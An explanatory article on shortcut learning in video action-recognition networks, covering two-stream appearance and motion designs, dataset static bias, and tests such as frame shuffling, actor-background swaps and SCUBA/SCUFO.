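# Shortcut learning in video classifiers with appearance and motion streams

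## How video classifiers use appearance and motion, and when a cue is spurious

A video classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a label from a fixed list to a short clip. When the labels name human actions, such as brushing teeth or riding a bike, researchers call the task action recognition. Developers train the network on many labelled clips, then measure how often it correctly labels clips it was not trained on. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists behaviour analysis, video retrieval and human-robot interaction among the uses of action recognition.

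That count does not show what in the clip produced the right label. Besides the movement itself, a clip contains a place, objects, people's clothes and camera work, and any of these may accompany the action often enough for a classifier to use it instead of the movement.

A network may label a clip of a person walking across a golf course "golf swinging" because of the background, although the person is plainly walking. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to illustrate the problem. Ordinary testing can easily miss it because the training and test clips come from the same collection. In both sets, people swing golf clubs on golf courses, so a network that has learned to detect fairways scores well on both.

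A rule of this kind is a **shortcut**, a decision rule that works on the training data and similar test data but fails when a cue unrelated to the intended task changes. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated the class, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on similar pictures cannot show which rule the network learned, so the test data must differ from the training data in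 a known way.

A **spurious cue** is a feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not part of what the label is meant to describe. Examples are location in the toy problem and the golf course in clips labeled "golf swing". Spurious cues are properties of the data, and a particular network may ignore them, so finding them in a dataset does not establish that the network has learned a shortcut. Collecting more clips does not eliminate these cues, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually contain many.

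### The datasets

Five datasets are common in this literature. UCF101, from 2012, has 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 human actions. HMDB51, from 2011, has 6,849 clips in 51 classes. Most of the clips come from films, and many show different actions in the same scene. Kinetics-400, from 2017, has about 240,000 training clips and 20,000 validation clips from YouTube, each around ten seconds long, in 400 classes. Something-Something V2, from 2018, has 220,847 clips of people doing basic things with everyday objects, in 174 classes such as "closing something". Diving48 has about 18,000 clips of dives in 48 classes, so recognising a swimming pool doesn't help distinguish the classes.

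Video datasets differ considerably in how easily the class can be guessed from a single frame. Zhu and colleagues call UCF101 and Kinetics-400 scene-focused because one frame is often enough. For example, a visible bike is enough to guess "riding a bike", and a cricket pitch is enough to guess "cricket bowling". In Something-Something, by contrast, the first frame of someone dropping an object may look just like the first frame of someone picking one up.

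### Optical flow

Many video models compute motion before running the network, rather than having the network infer it from raw frames. They represent it as **optical flow**, which gives the displacement of each pixel from one frame to the next.

Suppose the head of a golf club is at column 40, row 60 of one frame, and at column 44, row 58 of the next, counting rows from the top. The flow at that pixel is (4, −2), meaning four pixels right and two up. The grass behind it doesn't move, so its flow is (0, 0). If the camera also pans so that the whole picture shifts five pixels to the right, the flow becomes (5, 0) for the grass and (9, −2) for the club head. Neither vector alone shows how much of the motion came from the golfer and how much from the camera.

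In *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) subtracted the average flow from every pixel to compensate for camera motion. In a picture of four pixels, three of grass and one of club, the average during the pan is (6, −0.5). Subtraction leaves (−1, 0.5) for the grass and (3, −1.5) for the club, the same values it leaves when the camera stands still. On UCF101 the correction raised accuracy from 79.9 to 81.0 percent. Subtracting one average cancels only a uniform shift, so it cannot undo a zoom, which moves pixels at the edge further than pixels in the middle. Simonyan and Zisserman listed explicit handling of camera motion as something their model still lacked.

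Optical flow is an estimate and can be wrong. An algorithm searches for the displacement field that varies smoothly across the picture and keeps the brightness of each point roughly constant between frames. The field contains no colour, but it keeps some traces of appearance, such as the outline of whatever moves.

### Two streams, and how models combine them

Simonyan and Zisserman's 2014 design has two separate convolutional networks. The **appearance stream** takes a single RGB frame, and the **motion stream** takes a stack of flow fields from L consecutive pairs of frames. Each field has one channel for horizontal displacement and one for vertical, so the input has 2L channels, or 20 when L = 10. At test time, the model samples 25 frames spread over the clip, runs both networks at each and averages the scores.

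Each stream ends in a probability for every class. **Late fusion** combines the streams only at the end, from their scores or final features. In the common version it is a weighted average:

s(c) = w · p_A(c) + (1 − w) · p_M(c)

Here p_A(c) and p_M(c) are the probabilities that the appearance and motion streams give to class c, w is a weight between 0 and 1, and the model returns the class with the highest s(c). Changing w can change the prediction even when both streams' outputs stay the same. Suppose that, for the walker on the golf course, the appearance stream gives 0.90 to "golf swing" and 0.05 to "walking", while the motion stream gives 0.15 and 0.70. With w = 1/2, the fused scores are 0.525 for the swing and 0.375 for walking, so the model gets the clip wrong. With w = 1/3, they are 0.40 and about 0.48, so it gets the clip right. Simonyan and Zisserman tried plain averaging and also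 a linear classifier (a support vector machine) trained on both streams' scores, which did about a point better.

Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, kept the two streams but replaced the networks inside them with ones that use 3D filters. An ordinary image filter covers a small square of pixels, while a 3D filter also spans several frames and so can respond to change over time. Their model, I3D (for "inflated 3D"), starts from a network trained on photographs, repeats each of its filters N times along the time axis and divides the weights by N. They chose that scaling so that a "boring" video, made of one repeated photograph, produces the same response as the photograph did in the original network. An RGB I3D network initialized this way therefore starts as a still-image classifier, and any sensitivity to movement comes from later training on video. Carreira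 and Zisserman separately trained one network on clips of 64 RGB frames and another on sequences of 64 flow fields, then averaged their predictions.

Both papers report each stream's accuracy on its own, in percent:

| Model and dataset | Appearance stream | Motion stream | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and Zisserman, UCF101 | 73.0 | 83.7 | 86.9 |
| Simonyan and Zisserman, HMDB51 | 40.5 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
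| Carreira and Zisserman, UCF101 | 84.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Carreira and Zisserman, HMDB51 | 49.8 | 61.9 | 66.4 |
| Carreira and Zisserman, Kinetics-400 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 74.2 |

The appearance stream in the top row reached 73.0 percent on UCF101 with only its last layer trained on action videos. The layers below it were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Features learned for naming objects in photographs were therefore enough to label nearly three quarters of the clips correctly.

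Flow is more accurate than RGB on the two older datasets but less accurate on Kinetics-400. Carreira and Zisserman suspect that camera motion is the reason. Kinetics seemed to have far more of it when they inspected the videos, and this may make actions harder to classify from flow. They also often struggled to recognise Kinetics actions from flow by eye. Another possible explanation is that Kinetics labels are easier to identify from a still image, and accuracies like these aren't enough to tell which is right.

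A motion stream is not necessarily precise either. The 2014 model did worst on the class "hammering". Its appearance stream confused hammering with head massage, probably because faces are prominent in both, and its motion stream confused it with brushing teeth, because a hand moves up and down in both.

### SlowFast, and models with a single stream

A stream can also pass features into another stream partway through the network, over a link called a **cross connection**. Zhu and colleagues call this family of methods early fusion. Such links make it harder to credit a prediction to one stream or the other.

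The best-known example uses no optical flow. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that feeds RGB frames to two streams at different rates. In the standard version, the Slow stream takes 4 frames from a 64-frame clip and the Fast stream takes 32. The Fast stream has an eighth as many channels, so it captures less spatial detail and accounts for only about a fifth of the computation. Connections at four points pass the Fast stream's features into the Slow stream. The model then joins the two streams' final feature vectors and classifies the result with a single layer.

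On Kinetics-400, a Slow network trained alone reached 72.6 percent accuracy, and a Fast network trained alone reached 51.7 percent. Joining the two only at the end gave 73.5 percent, and adding the best cross connections gave 75.6 percent. The cross connections therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement over the Slow network.

Whether SlowFast has separate appearance and motion streams is debatable. "SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition" notes that the model can be described as a single-stream architecture running at two frame rates, and Zhu and colleagues don't class it as a two-stream network because its streams differ in speed, not in type of input. The Slow stream can pick up some motion, since four frames spread over two seconds are enough to show that a person has crossed a fairway. The Fast stream receives full-colour images, but the colour adds little, as the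 model still reached 75.5 percent accuracy when that stream was given grey frames.

A single-stream 3D network takes the clip as one block of pixels and applies 3D filters throughout. A video transformer cuts the clip into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and uses self-attention (a learned weighting) to combine each vector with those from other positions and times. Both designs take in colour and movement together and mix them from the first layers on, so neither has a separate motion input that can be switched off.

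### What is in use now

Single-stream transformers now dominate the field, and Fadaei and Dehaqani (2025) describe them as the state of the art in *Enhancing Video Understanding*. *A Universal Action Space for General Behavior Analysis* (2026) lists common criticisms of the flow-based two-stream design: late fusion limits how finely appearance and motion can interact, errors in the precomputed flow carry over into the result, and the model captures long-range structure poorly. The flow images also take up a lot of storage. Zhu and colleagues estimate that those for Kinetics-400 alone fill 4.5 terabytes.

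Leading models now perform well without optical flow, even where movement matters most. *Exploring Multi-Order Self-Similarity for Motion Understanding* (2026) compares models on Something-Something V2 and lists 73.0 percent for the single-stream transformer UniFormerV2 and 74.3 percent for V-JEPA, which learns from unlabelled video by predicting the content of hidden regions. According to *Brain-Aligned Multi-Stream Video Transformers with Sparse Self-Selection* (2026), the most recent models pre-train on billions of unlabelled clips from the web.

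Researchers still develop two-stream models. *A Heterogeneous Two-Stream Framework for Video Action Recognition with Comparative Fusion Analysis* (2026) pairs a small transformer for frames with a convolutional network for flow, and *Two-Stream temporal transformer for video action classification* (2026) applies self-attention to frames and flow together.

Video language models, also recent, attach a visual network to a large language model and answer questions about a clip in words. They have been weaker on movement than one might expect. In *MotionBench* (2025), nearly all the models scored close to chance at counting repetitions of a movement, yet did well on questions about the objects involved. The paper suggests that their training captions, often built from descriptions of still images, emphasise objects. *FineBench* (2026) compared 15 models and found them consistently worse at recognising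 how a person moves than what a person does with an object. *VideoNet* (2026) found room for improvement on specialised actions, and even the best models struggled when given a few example clips to learn from. Such results go out of date quickly, and the conclusions of *FineBench* concern open models such as Qwen2.5-VL. Difficulty with movement is what one would expect from a model that relied mostly on objects and places, but it does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut.

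### Static or dynamic, relevant or spurious

**Static information** is what a single frame shows, such as colour, texture, objects and scene. **Dynamic information** can be seen only by comparing several frames. It is mostly motion, but it also includes changes without movement, such as a lamp lighting up.

"Appearance" and "motion", by contrast, name a model's inputs and match static and dynamic information only roughly. The 2014 appearance stream takes one frame at a time, so each of its predictions can use only static information. I3D's RGB stream takes 64 frames and can pick up a lot of movement.

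Whether a cue is static or dynamic is also a separate matter from whether it has anything to do with the label. For "golf swing" the two distinctions give four cases:

| | Relevant to the label | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| **Static** | The golfer's posture | The golf course |
| **Dynamic** | The swing | A habitual camera pan |

Suppose people who film golf swings usually pan the camera to follow the ball. The pan then correlates with the label in the data as reliably as the grass does, and a network can learn it just as well.

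Separate streams divide cues into appearance and motion, but they don't separate relevant cues from spurious ones. In a golf video, the appearance stream receives both the golfer's posture and the golf course, and the motion stream receives both the swing and the camera pan. Evidence that a model depends mostly on its motion stream therefore does not show that it avoids shortcuts, and a model that depends on its appearance stream may be using relevant cues.

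Whether a cue is spurious depends on what the label is meant to name, which people have to decide. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) lists "Moving away from something with your camera" as a class in Something-Something V2, and for that class camera motion is what the classifier should recognise. Kinetics-400 mixes labels that depend on motion with labels that depend on appearance. Carreira and Zisserman note that telling swimming styles apart takes temporal reasoning, while telling wind instruments apart takes a look at the instrument.

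Whether a scene is a spurious cue also depends on what the classifier is for. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If a coach wants software that finds golf swings, the course is a spurious cue, because the software should detect a swing in a living room and ignore a walk down the fairway. *Evaluating Two-Stream CNN for Video Classification* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2015) considers a different use, sorting web videos into broad categories such as "skiing". Someone searching that category may be happy with a clip of friends waiting at the ski lift, in which case the snowy slope is part of what the label covers.

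A scene can be legitimate evidence in a weaker sense, even for the coach, because golf swings are more common on golf courses. Li and colleagues grant that static cues can carry valuable information. If the movement is blurred or half hidden, relying on the setting is reasonable. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but their performance drops much less than that of networks when those surroundings are missing. The walker on the golf course is a worse case than a blurred clip because the movement is clear and the setting overrides it.

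Relevant cues can also mislead. Playing guitar involves a guitar, but a network that labels every clip containing one "playing guitar" will be wrong whenever someone is only carrying it. Li and colleagues count this as **foreground static bias**, which is reliance on the still appearance of the actor or of objects in use. They distinguish it from **scene bias**, which is reliance on the background or place. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same mistake in image classifiers that label a cat with elephant-skin texture an elephant. Texture is a real attribute of an object, but these classifiers rely on it as if it were enough to identify the object.

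## What can be classified without seeing the action

Researchers can test for shortcuts by withholding the action and measuring how often a classifier still predicts the right label. They have given classifiers a single frame, a scene without the person in it, frames in random order, or a written list of the objects in view. Any accuracy above chance must come from the information that remains.

### One frame instead of a clip

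Patrick, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping Your Eye on the Ball*, trained a video transformer on one randomly chosen frame per video and compared it with a model that took several frames. Accuracies are in percent:

| Input | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 73.2 | 27.1 |
| Several frames | 79.7 | 66.5 |
| Gap | 6.5 | 39.4 |

On Kinetics-400, a single frame gave more than nine tenths of the full accuracy. On Something-Something V2, it gave about two fifths, still far above the 0.6 percent expected from random guessing among 174 classes. Patrick and colleagues conclude that motion matters much less on Kinetics-400.

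A single frame contains relevant static cues, such as the golfer's posture, as well as shortcuts, so the 73.2 percent is not the share of clips that a shortcut can solve. A model with several frames also has several chances of a clear view, so the 6.5-point gap does not isolate what motion adds.

### The scene without the person

Removing the person takes away posture as well as movement. In early tests of this kind, Vu and colleagues predicted actions from static scenes in 2014, and He and colleagues tested recognition without the human in 2016. *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) describes two complementary edits from this line of work. One puts the segmented human figure on a black or grey background. The other cuts the figure out or paints over it, leaving only the background.

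Shvetsova and colleagues point out that imperfectly painting over a person in a video leaves artifacts, and that cutting the person out can leak information. A hole in the shape of someone swinging a club, for example, still shows the posture.

### Measuring representation bias

Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, turned this kind of test into a number that describes a dataset. They define the **representation bias** of a dataset D towards a representation φ as

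B(D, φ) = log( M(D, φ) / M_rnd )

A representation φ is some kind of information taken from the video, such as the objects in it. M(D, φ) is the best accuracy any algorithm can reach on D using φ alone, M_rnd is the accuracy of random guessing, and the logarithm is natural.

In a dataset of ten equally common actions, guessing is right 10 percent of the time. If a classifier that uses only the scene is right 40 percent of the time, the scene bias is log(40/10) = log 4, or about 1.39. A classifier no better than guessing gives a bias of log 1 = 0, and one that is always right gives log 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for this dataset.

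Nobody can try every algorithm, so Li, Li and Vasconcelos tried one for each kind of information. They took three copies of the same image network, one trained to recognise objects in photographs, one scenes, and one attributes of people. Without training these networks further, they used them to turn each video frame into a list of 2,048 numbers, then trained a linear classifier to predict the action from that list. For each test clip, they averaged the classifier's scores over 25 frames.

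The table below lists some of their object biases. Its accuracy column is chance accuracy multiplied by e^B, which reverses the formula. KTH is an early dataset of six actions filmed under controlled conditions.

| Dataset | Classes | Object bias | Accuracy this implies (percent) | Highest possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 74 | 1.79 |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 | 47 | 3.93 |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 76 | 4.62 |
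| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 23 | 5.99 |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 9 | 3.87 |

The bias has to be interpreted alongside the number of classes. KTH and Diving48 have almost the same object bias, but a classifier using object features correctly labels about three quarters of KTH clips and only about a tenth of Diving48 clips. Kinetics has the highest object bias, even though such a classifier mislabels most of its clips, because chance accuracy is only 0.25 percent. Li, Li and Vasconcelos noticed that bias tends to rise with the number of classes and expected the problem to grow with newer datasets. Some of that rise comes from the formula, since the highest possible bias is the logarithm of the number of classes.

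The term "scene bias" is also imprecise here, because the frames still showed the person and a network trained on scenes may well respond to people too. Within each dataset, the object, scene and people biases were similar (4.33, 4.09 and 4.23 for UCF101), which suggests that the three networks picked up much of the same information.

### How Diving48 came to score low

*RESOUND* also introduced Diving48, which its creators designed to have little static bias so they could test whether action recognition needs long-term movement. They could not have tested this with a dataset that a piano detector could solve. Competitive diving suited the purpose because nearly every clip has a board, a pool and spectators, the divers look much alike, and no background object reveals which dive it is.

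The sport's governing body also defines the dives exactly. Each of the 48 classes is a combination of take-off, number of somersaults, number of twists and flight position. Class 32, for example, is a backward take-off with one and a half somersaults and half a twist, in the free position. Some classes differ only in the number of somersaults, and others only in whether the diver is in a tuck or a pike (bent at the waist with straight legs).

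The clips come from recordings of major competitions. Paid online workers copied the dive type from the information board shown before each dive and marked where the dive began and ended. Three workers marked each dive, and a majority vote settled disagreements. This gave 18,404 clips, with 16,067 for training and 2,337 for testing.

### The shuffled-frame result

Four years later, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, challenged the dataset's reputation. They trained networks on clips that kept every frame but in random order, tested them on clips shuffled in the same way, and compared them with networks trained and tested on clips in the original order.

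Kowal and colleagues trained the two halves of SlowFast as separate networks, a Slow one that took 8 frames and a Fast one that took 32, with the frames in either normal or shuffled order. All the networks started from weights trained on Kinetics-400. An earlier version of the study, *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022), specifies that the shuffled and normal networks also had the same training settings. Without the frame order, both the Slow and Fast networks kept much of their accuracy on Diving48 and Kinetics-400 but lost more on Something-Something V2. The researchers concluded that Diving48 is biased towards static information after all, and that Something-Something V2 better tests whether a model captures dynamics.

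Frame order matters on Something-Something V2 because some of its classes look like each other played backwards. Moving something from left to right and moving it from right to left are two such classes. On Diving48, the low bias scores and the shuffling result measure different things, so both can be correct even though they seem to contradict each other.

The bias scores come from networks that never trained on diving. Features learned for naming objects in photographs may be poor at telling a tuck from a pike, but the difference is visible in a single frame, and a network trained on dives can learn it. In *RESOUND*, a network trained on RGB frames from Diving48 reached 16.8 percent accuracy, well above the 9 percent implied by the object bias. With 16.8 percent in the formula, the bias is about 2.08 instead of 1.48. The same design reached 19.6 percent with optical flow and 20.3 percent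 with both, so still frames alone gave more than four fifths of the two-stream accuracy. The published biases are therefore lower bounds, and the bound for Diving48 is loose.

A shuffled clip also contains more information than a single frame. The linear classifier in *RESOUND* scored each frame separately, whereas a network that receives 8 or 32 frames together can combine the take-off in one with the body position in another. It might also estimate the number of somersaults from how many frames show the diver upside down, which would involve comparing frames and so would use dynamic information in a weak sense. The shuffling result is therefore good evidence that networks can classify Diving48 clips without the order of the frames, but weaker evidence that they need only the information in a single frame.

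The two studies also use different baselines. *RESOUND* compares accuracy with chance, and Kowal and colleagues compare it with the same network's accuracy on ordered frames. A network that is bad at using order may lose little accuracy when the frames are shuffled, even if order is what separates the classes. There is some evidence that longer stretches of movement help on Diving48. In *RESOUND*, the accuracy of a 3D network rose from 11.5 percent with 8 frames to 21.0 percent with 32.

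The way the dataset was split may be a simpler problem. Its creators divided each competition's clips between the training and test sets to avoid biases for certain competitions. Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues (2021), in *Recur, Attend or Convolve?*, think this makes bias worse, because testing on the same venues doesn't measure whether a network can recognise a dive at a pool it hasn't seen. If some dives are more common at some venues, a network could use the pool to identify the dive. A general-purpose scene network could easily miss this cue because all the pictures are of swimming pools.

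### Lists of objects instead of video

A 2025 audit by Shvetsova and colleagues replaces the video with text. They took eight frames from each clip and had a vision-language model describe each one. A separate language model then reduced the descriptions to lists of objects, or to verbs with the objects taken out. This method can remove the person's movement without leaving a blank area in the image, and it needs no human labelling.

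This depends on the descriptions being accurate. In a check of 761 objects the model listed from 100 frames of UCF101, people confirmed that 87.6 percent were visible, and the researchers judged that the model had invented about 6 percent of the total.

The audit separates two ways of getting from an object to a label. **Common-sense bias** is what a language model can guess without having seen the dataset, for instance that a clip with a piano in it is probably "playing piano". To measure it, the researchers compared the text of each list with the text of each label and chose the closest label. **Dataset bias** is what a classifier can learn from the training clips, for instance that mirrors and bouquets of flowers often appear with "apply makeup". To measure this, they trained a linear classifier on the same descriptions. Accuracies in percent were:

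| Dataset | Objects, untrained | Objects, trained | Verbs, untrained | Verbs, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 63.3 | 80.3 | 50.8 | 73.5 |
| Kinetics-400 | 45.9 | 60.7 | 24.8 | 42.2 |
| Something-Something V2 | 5.3 | 13.6 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

A classifier given only a list of objects can label four fifths of UCF101 correctly. Shvetsova and colleagues take the improvement with training as a sign that labels correlate with unrelated objects in these datasets. Such correlations probably explain part of the improvement, but training can also teach a classifier how a dataset uses its labels. On UCF101 and Kinetics-400, classification from verbs improved even more with training than classification from objects, which unrelated objects can't easily explain.

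The audit also tested how much frame order adds when the descriptions include objects, their arrangement and visible activities. On Kinetics-400, the untrained method reached 39.7 percent from the middle frame, 46.6 percent from an average over all eight frames and 48.0 percent from the frames in sequence. Averaging, which ignores order, accounted for 6.9 of the 8.3 points gained over the middle frame. This result is only weak evidence about movement itself, because descriptions of still frames contain little information about it.

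Shvetsova and colleagues then removed the test clips that could be solved from objects alone. They trained three classifiers, used each with three wordings of the prompt, and dropped a clip only if all nine combinations labelled it correctly. This removed 73 percent of the test clips in UCF101 and 55 percent in Kinetics-400, but only 7 percent in Something-Something V2. On the remaining clips, the accuracy of one video model fell from 85.0 to 71.9 percent on Kinetics-400 and from 57.1 to 54.7 percent on Something-Something V2.

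One would expect such a drop if the model relies on objects, but also if clips with clearly recognisable objects are simply easier, for example because they are well lit or show the action from a typical angle. The mix of classes also accounts for part of the drop. When the researchers removed the same number of clips but kept the original proportions of the classes, the first model scored 75.5 percent on Kinetics-400 instead of 71.9.

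Video language models need a slightly different audit because they answer questions. The 2026 audit Video-Index covers multiple-choice video benchmarks, where the wording of the question or the options can reveal the answer without the video.

### Whether a model takes the shortcut

All of these audits train or build a separate classifier for the reduced input, so a model trained on full videos may have learned something else. For example, if one of the two Kinetics-400 models at the start of this section is right on 73.2 percent of the test clips and the other on 79.7 percent, both must be right on at least 52.9 percent (73.2 + 79.7 − 100). One frame is enough to label those clips correctly, but it is impossible to tell from the scores whether the model with several frames used the golf course, the posture or the swing.

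Likewise, a network trained on shuffled dives had to learn without temporal order, but one trained on normal dives may depend heavily on it. Kowal and colleagues also examined normally trained networks, using a metric that counts the units carrying static and dynamic information.

A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. An audit can miss a cue because its classifier is too weak to find it, as with the 16.8 percent score on Diving48, and a larger network trained on the full videos may still find it.

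Finding out what a particular model uses requires training it normally, then withholding something from it. Broomé and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch on the original Diving48 clips, then tested them on clips in which a plain box covered the diver in every frame. If the networks had learned only from the divers, accuracy should have fallen to 2.1 percent, the level of random guessing. A 3D network that scored 50.1 percent on normal clips still scored about 9.6 percent with the divers hidden. A recurrent network, which processes frames in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, had the same accuracy on normal clips but fell further, to about 6.8 percent.

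Broomé and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the divers and blurring everything else. A video transformer that was 30 percent accurate on normal clips scored about 5.9 percent in this test and about 7.5 percent when the divers were hidden. It did slightly better without the divers, even though they are the only part of the picture that should matter.

These results suggest that the networks learned a little from the pools, but the test doesn't rule out other cues. The box moves with the diver and changes shape as the diver tucks or stretches, so it may reveal part of the dive. The 2.1 percent baseline also assumes that all 48 dives are equally common. If they aren't, a network could beat it by learning only which dives are most common.

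## Tests that replace the scene or the actor

Covering the diver or blurring the pool leaves a network with less information than it had in training, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. Another kind of test keeps both actor and scene visible but places the actor in a scene typical of a different action, as with the walker on the golf course, and records whether the prediction matches the actor or the scene.

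Researchers tried to reduce scene bias before most of these tests existed. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained video networks with two extra penalties. One penalised features that let a second classifier recognise the type of scene. The other pushed the network to give every action the same probability when the people in a clip were masked out. The resulting features transferred better to other datasets and tasks, but this is only indirect evidence that the networks relied less on scenes.

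Real videos of actions in unusual places would give more direct evidence, but they are rare. Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 clips by hand for Mimetics, published in 2021. The clips show people miming 50 of the Kinetics-400 actions in unrelated surroundings.

### Pasting an actor into another scene

Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, automated the production of such conflicts in 2022. Their Human-centric Analysis Toolkit needs no new labels:

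1. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to people in each frame of clip A.
2. The program picks a different action class at random, then a clip B from that class.
3. The segmentation network marks the people in clip B, and an inpainting network fills those pixels to match the surroundings.
4. The program pastes the person from clip A onto the emptied clip B, frame by frame.
5. The classifier under test, without any retraining, labels the result.

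Suppose clip A shows "golf driving" and clip B shows "bowling". The composite places the golfer from clip A on the bowling lane from clip B. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.46 to "bowling" and 0.31 to "golf driving", it predicts "bowling". The composite then counts towards **swap background error**, the share of composites given clip B's label, and not towards **swap human accuracy**, the share given clip A's label.

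The toolkit pastes each actor onto three backgrounds. If the classifier predicts "golf driving" for the second composite and "playing tennis" for the third, it scores one in three on both measures for this golfer, and the third composite counts towards neither.

Chung and colleagues tested 74 networks trained on Kinetics-400. On average, the prediction matched the background in 29.5 percent of composites and the actor in 16.8 percent, both far above chance. It matched neither in the remaining 53.7 percent, so these results don't show that the networks usually follow the scene.

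Pre-training one design, the 152-layer ir-CSN, on a very large video collection raised its swap human accuracy from 19.5 to 25.3 percent, but its swap background error also rose, from 30.8 to 32.1 percent. Chung and colleagues suspect that such networks get better at recognising images in general, whether of people or of scenes.

Training on fewer frames also seemed to increase the reliance on backgrounds. With the people painted out of the clips, versions of one network trained on 8, 5 and 3 frames kept 67.9, 68.3 and 69.4 percent of their original accuracy. These differences are small, and the comparison used publicly released networks whose other settings may differ.

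In this toolkit, "background" includes whatever a person is holding. Moving a golfer onto the bowling lane from clip B removes the golf club but keeps a bowling ball that someone held in clip B. Swap background error therefore mixes scene bias with some foreground static bias.

A classifier might also fail on composites simply because they look unnatural. To check this, Chung and colleagues pasted actors onto backgrounds from other clips of the same class. One SlowFast network correctly labelled 78.1 percent of the original clips, 69.6 percent of the same-class composites and 18.2 percent of the composites whose background came from a random other class. The composites come from a subset of the clips, so the first two figures aren't strictly comparable, but pasting alone evidently doesn't cause most of the drop to 18.2 percent. It could still cause some of it, because the background of a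 same-class composite suggests the right label even if pasting has made the actor hard to recognise.

Networks with higher swap human accuracy also tended to do better on Mimetics, whose videos are not composites. This supports the synthetic test, although some correlation is to be expected if some networks are better overall.

### Image-text models and video language models

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) used the same composites to compare different types of model. Slow-Only is an ordinary video classifier. CLIP and SigLIP2, which were trained to match images with text, received only the middle frame of each clip. InternVL3 is a video language model that can take several frames.

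In the main comparison, each model chose among five labels, which were the actor's action, the background's action and three random wrong ones. Guessing would give 20 percent in each column:

| Model | Matches actor (percent) | Matches background (percent) | Mimetics accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.8 | 55.4 | 57.6 |
| CLIP | 29.3 | 53.7 | 46.8 |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5 | 58.9 | 49.0 |
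| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3 | 48.8 | 62.8 |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.7 | 48.4 | 66.6 |

InternVL3 did best, but even the larger version chose the background's label slightly more often than the actor's. Making the model almost ten times larger helped it choose the actor's label but hardly changed how often it chose the background's. Giving it more frames raised the actor's share and lowered the background's, which suggests that it used some information from movement, or at least from seeing the actor in several poses.

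All the models look more capable when choosing from five labels than from all 400. With the full list, Slow-Only matched the actor in 11.7 percent of composites and scored 6.3 percent on Mimetics.

Results also varied widely around these averages, depending on the background. CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89 percent of the time on backgrounds from that class, but it never predicted "playing clarinet" on backgrounds from clarinet videos. A weather map is distinctive, while people play the clarinet in many different places.

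The wording of the prompt also affects a language model's background error. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to consider only the person, its background error fell by 4.75 points. They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the prompt over 20 rounds, using the scores as feedback, and the best prompt reduced the error by 9.85 points. Telling GPT-4o mini to consider only the background increased the error. Some of its errors therefore came from how it interpreted the question, not from an inability to recognise the actor.

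### Separating the scene from the actor's still appearance

A network that attends to the actor may still have foreground static bias. Li and colleagues built two linked tests to distinguish this bias from scene bias.

The first, SCUBA, tests for static cues in the background. It keeps the actor in every frame and fills the rest of the picture with one still image, which is a photograph of a place, a computer-generated picture or a pattern of wavy stripes. In symbols, each new frame is

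x̂_t = m_t · x_t + (1 − m_t) · z

where x_t is the original frame, z is the new background, and the mask m_t is 1 on the actor's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The second test, SCUFO, tests for static cues in the foreground. It takes a single frame of a SCUBA clip and repeats it, so that nothing moves. A network that recognises actions from movement should do well on SCUBA and badly on SCUFO.

Li and colleagues combine the two in **contrasted accuracy**, which counts a clip as correct only if the network gets the SCUBA version right and the SCUFO version wrong. If a network labels the golfer "golf driving" both when he swings in front of the stripes and when he is frozen there, the clip scores zero, because the swing may have made no difference to the label.

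A small Video Swin transformer trained on Kinetics-400 correctly classified 74.0 percent of the original clips, 41.7 percent of the SCUBA clips and 18.2 percent of the SCUFO clips. Its contrasted accuracy was 25.9 percent.

To check that the actions were still recognisable, Li and colleagues asked paid online workers whether the moving parts of SCUBA clips showed the labelled action. The workers said yes for 85 percent of the Kinetics clips, 86 percent of the HMDB51 clips and 96 percent of the UCF101 clips. This partly answers the worry about unnatural videos. But the workers only had to confirm a label, which is much easier than choosing one from 400, so their 85 percent is not a fair benchmark for the network's 41.7 percent.

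Another test puts the moving actor and a motionless one in the same picture. For example, the golfer swings in front of the stripes while a motionless tennis player, cut from another clip, stands beside him. When Li and colleagues added such a figure to the striped clips, the transformer's accuracy fell from 44.8 to 25.3 percent. The extra clutter may explain some of the drop. But when the network was limited to the two actions shown, it picked the motionless figure's action in 27 percent of the clips.

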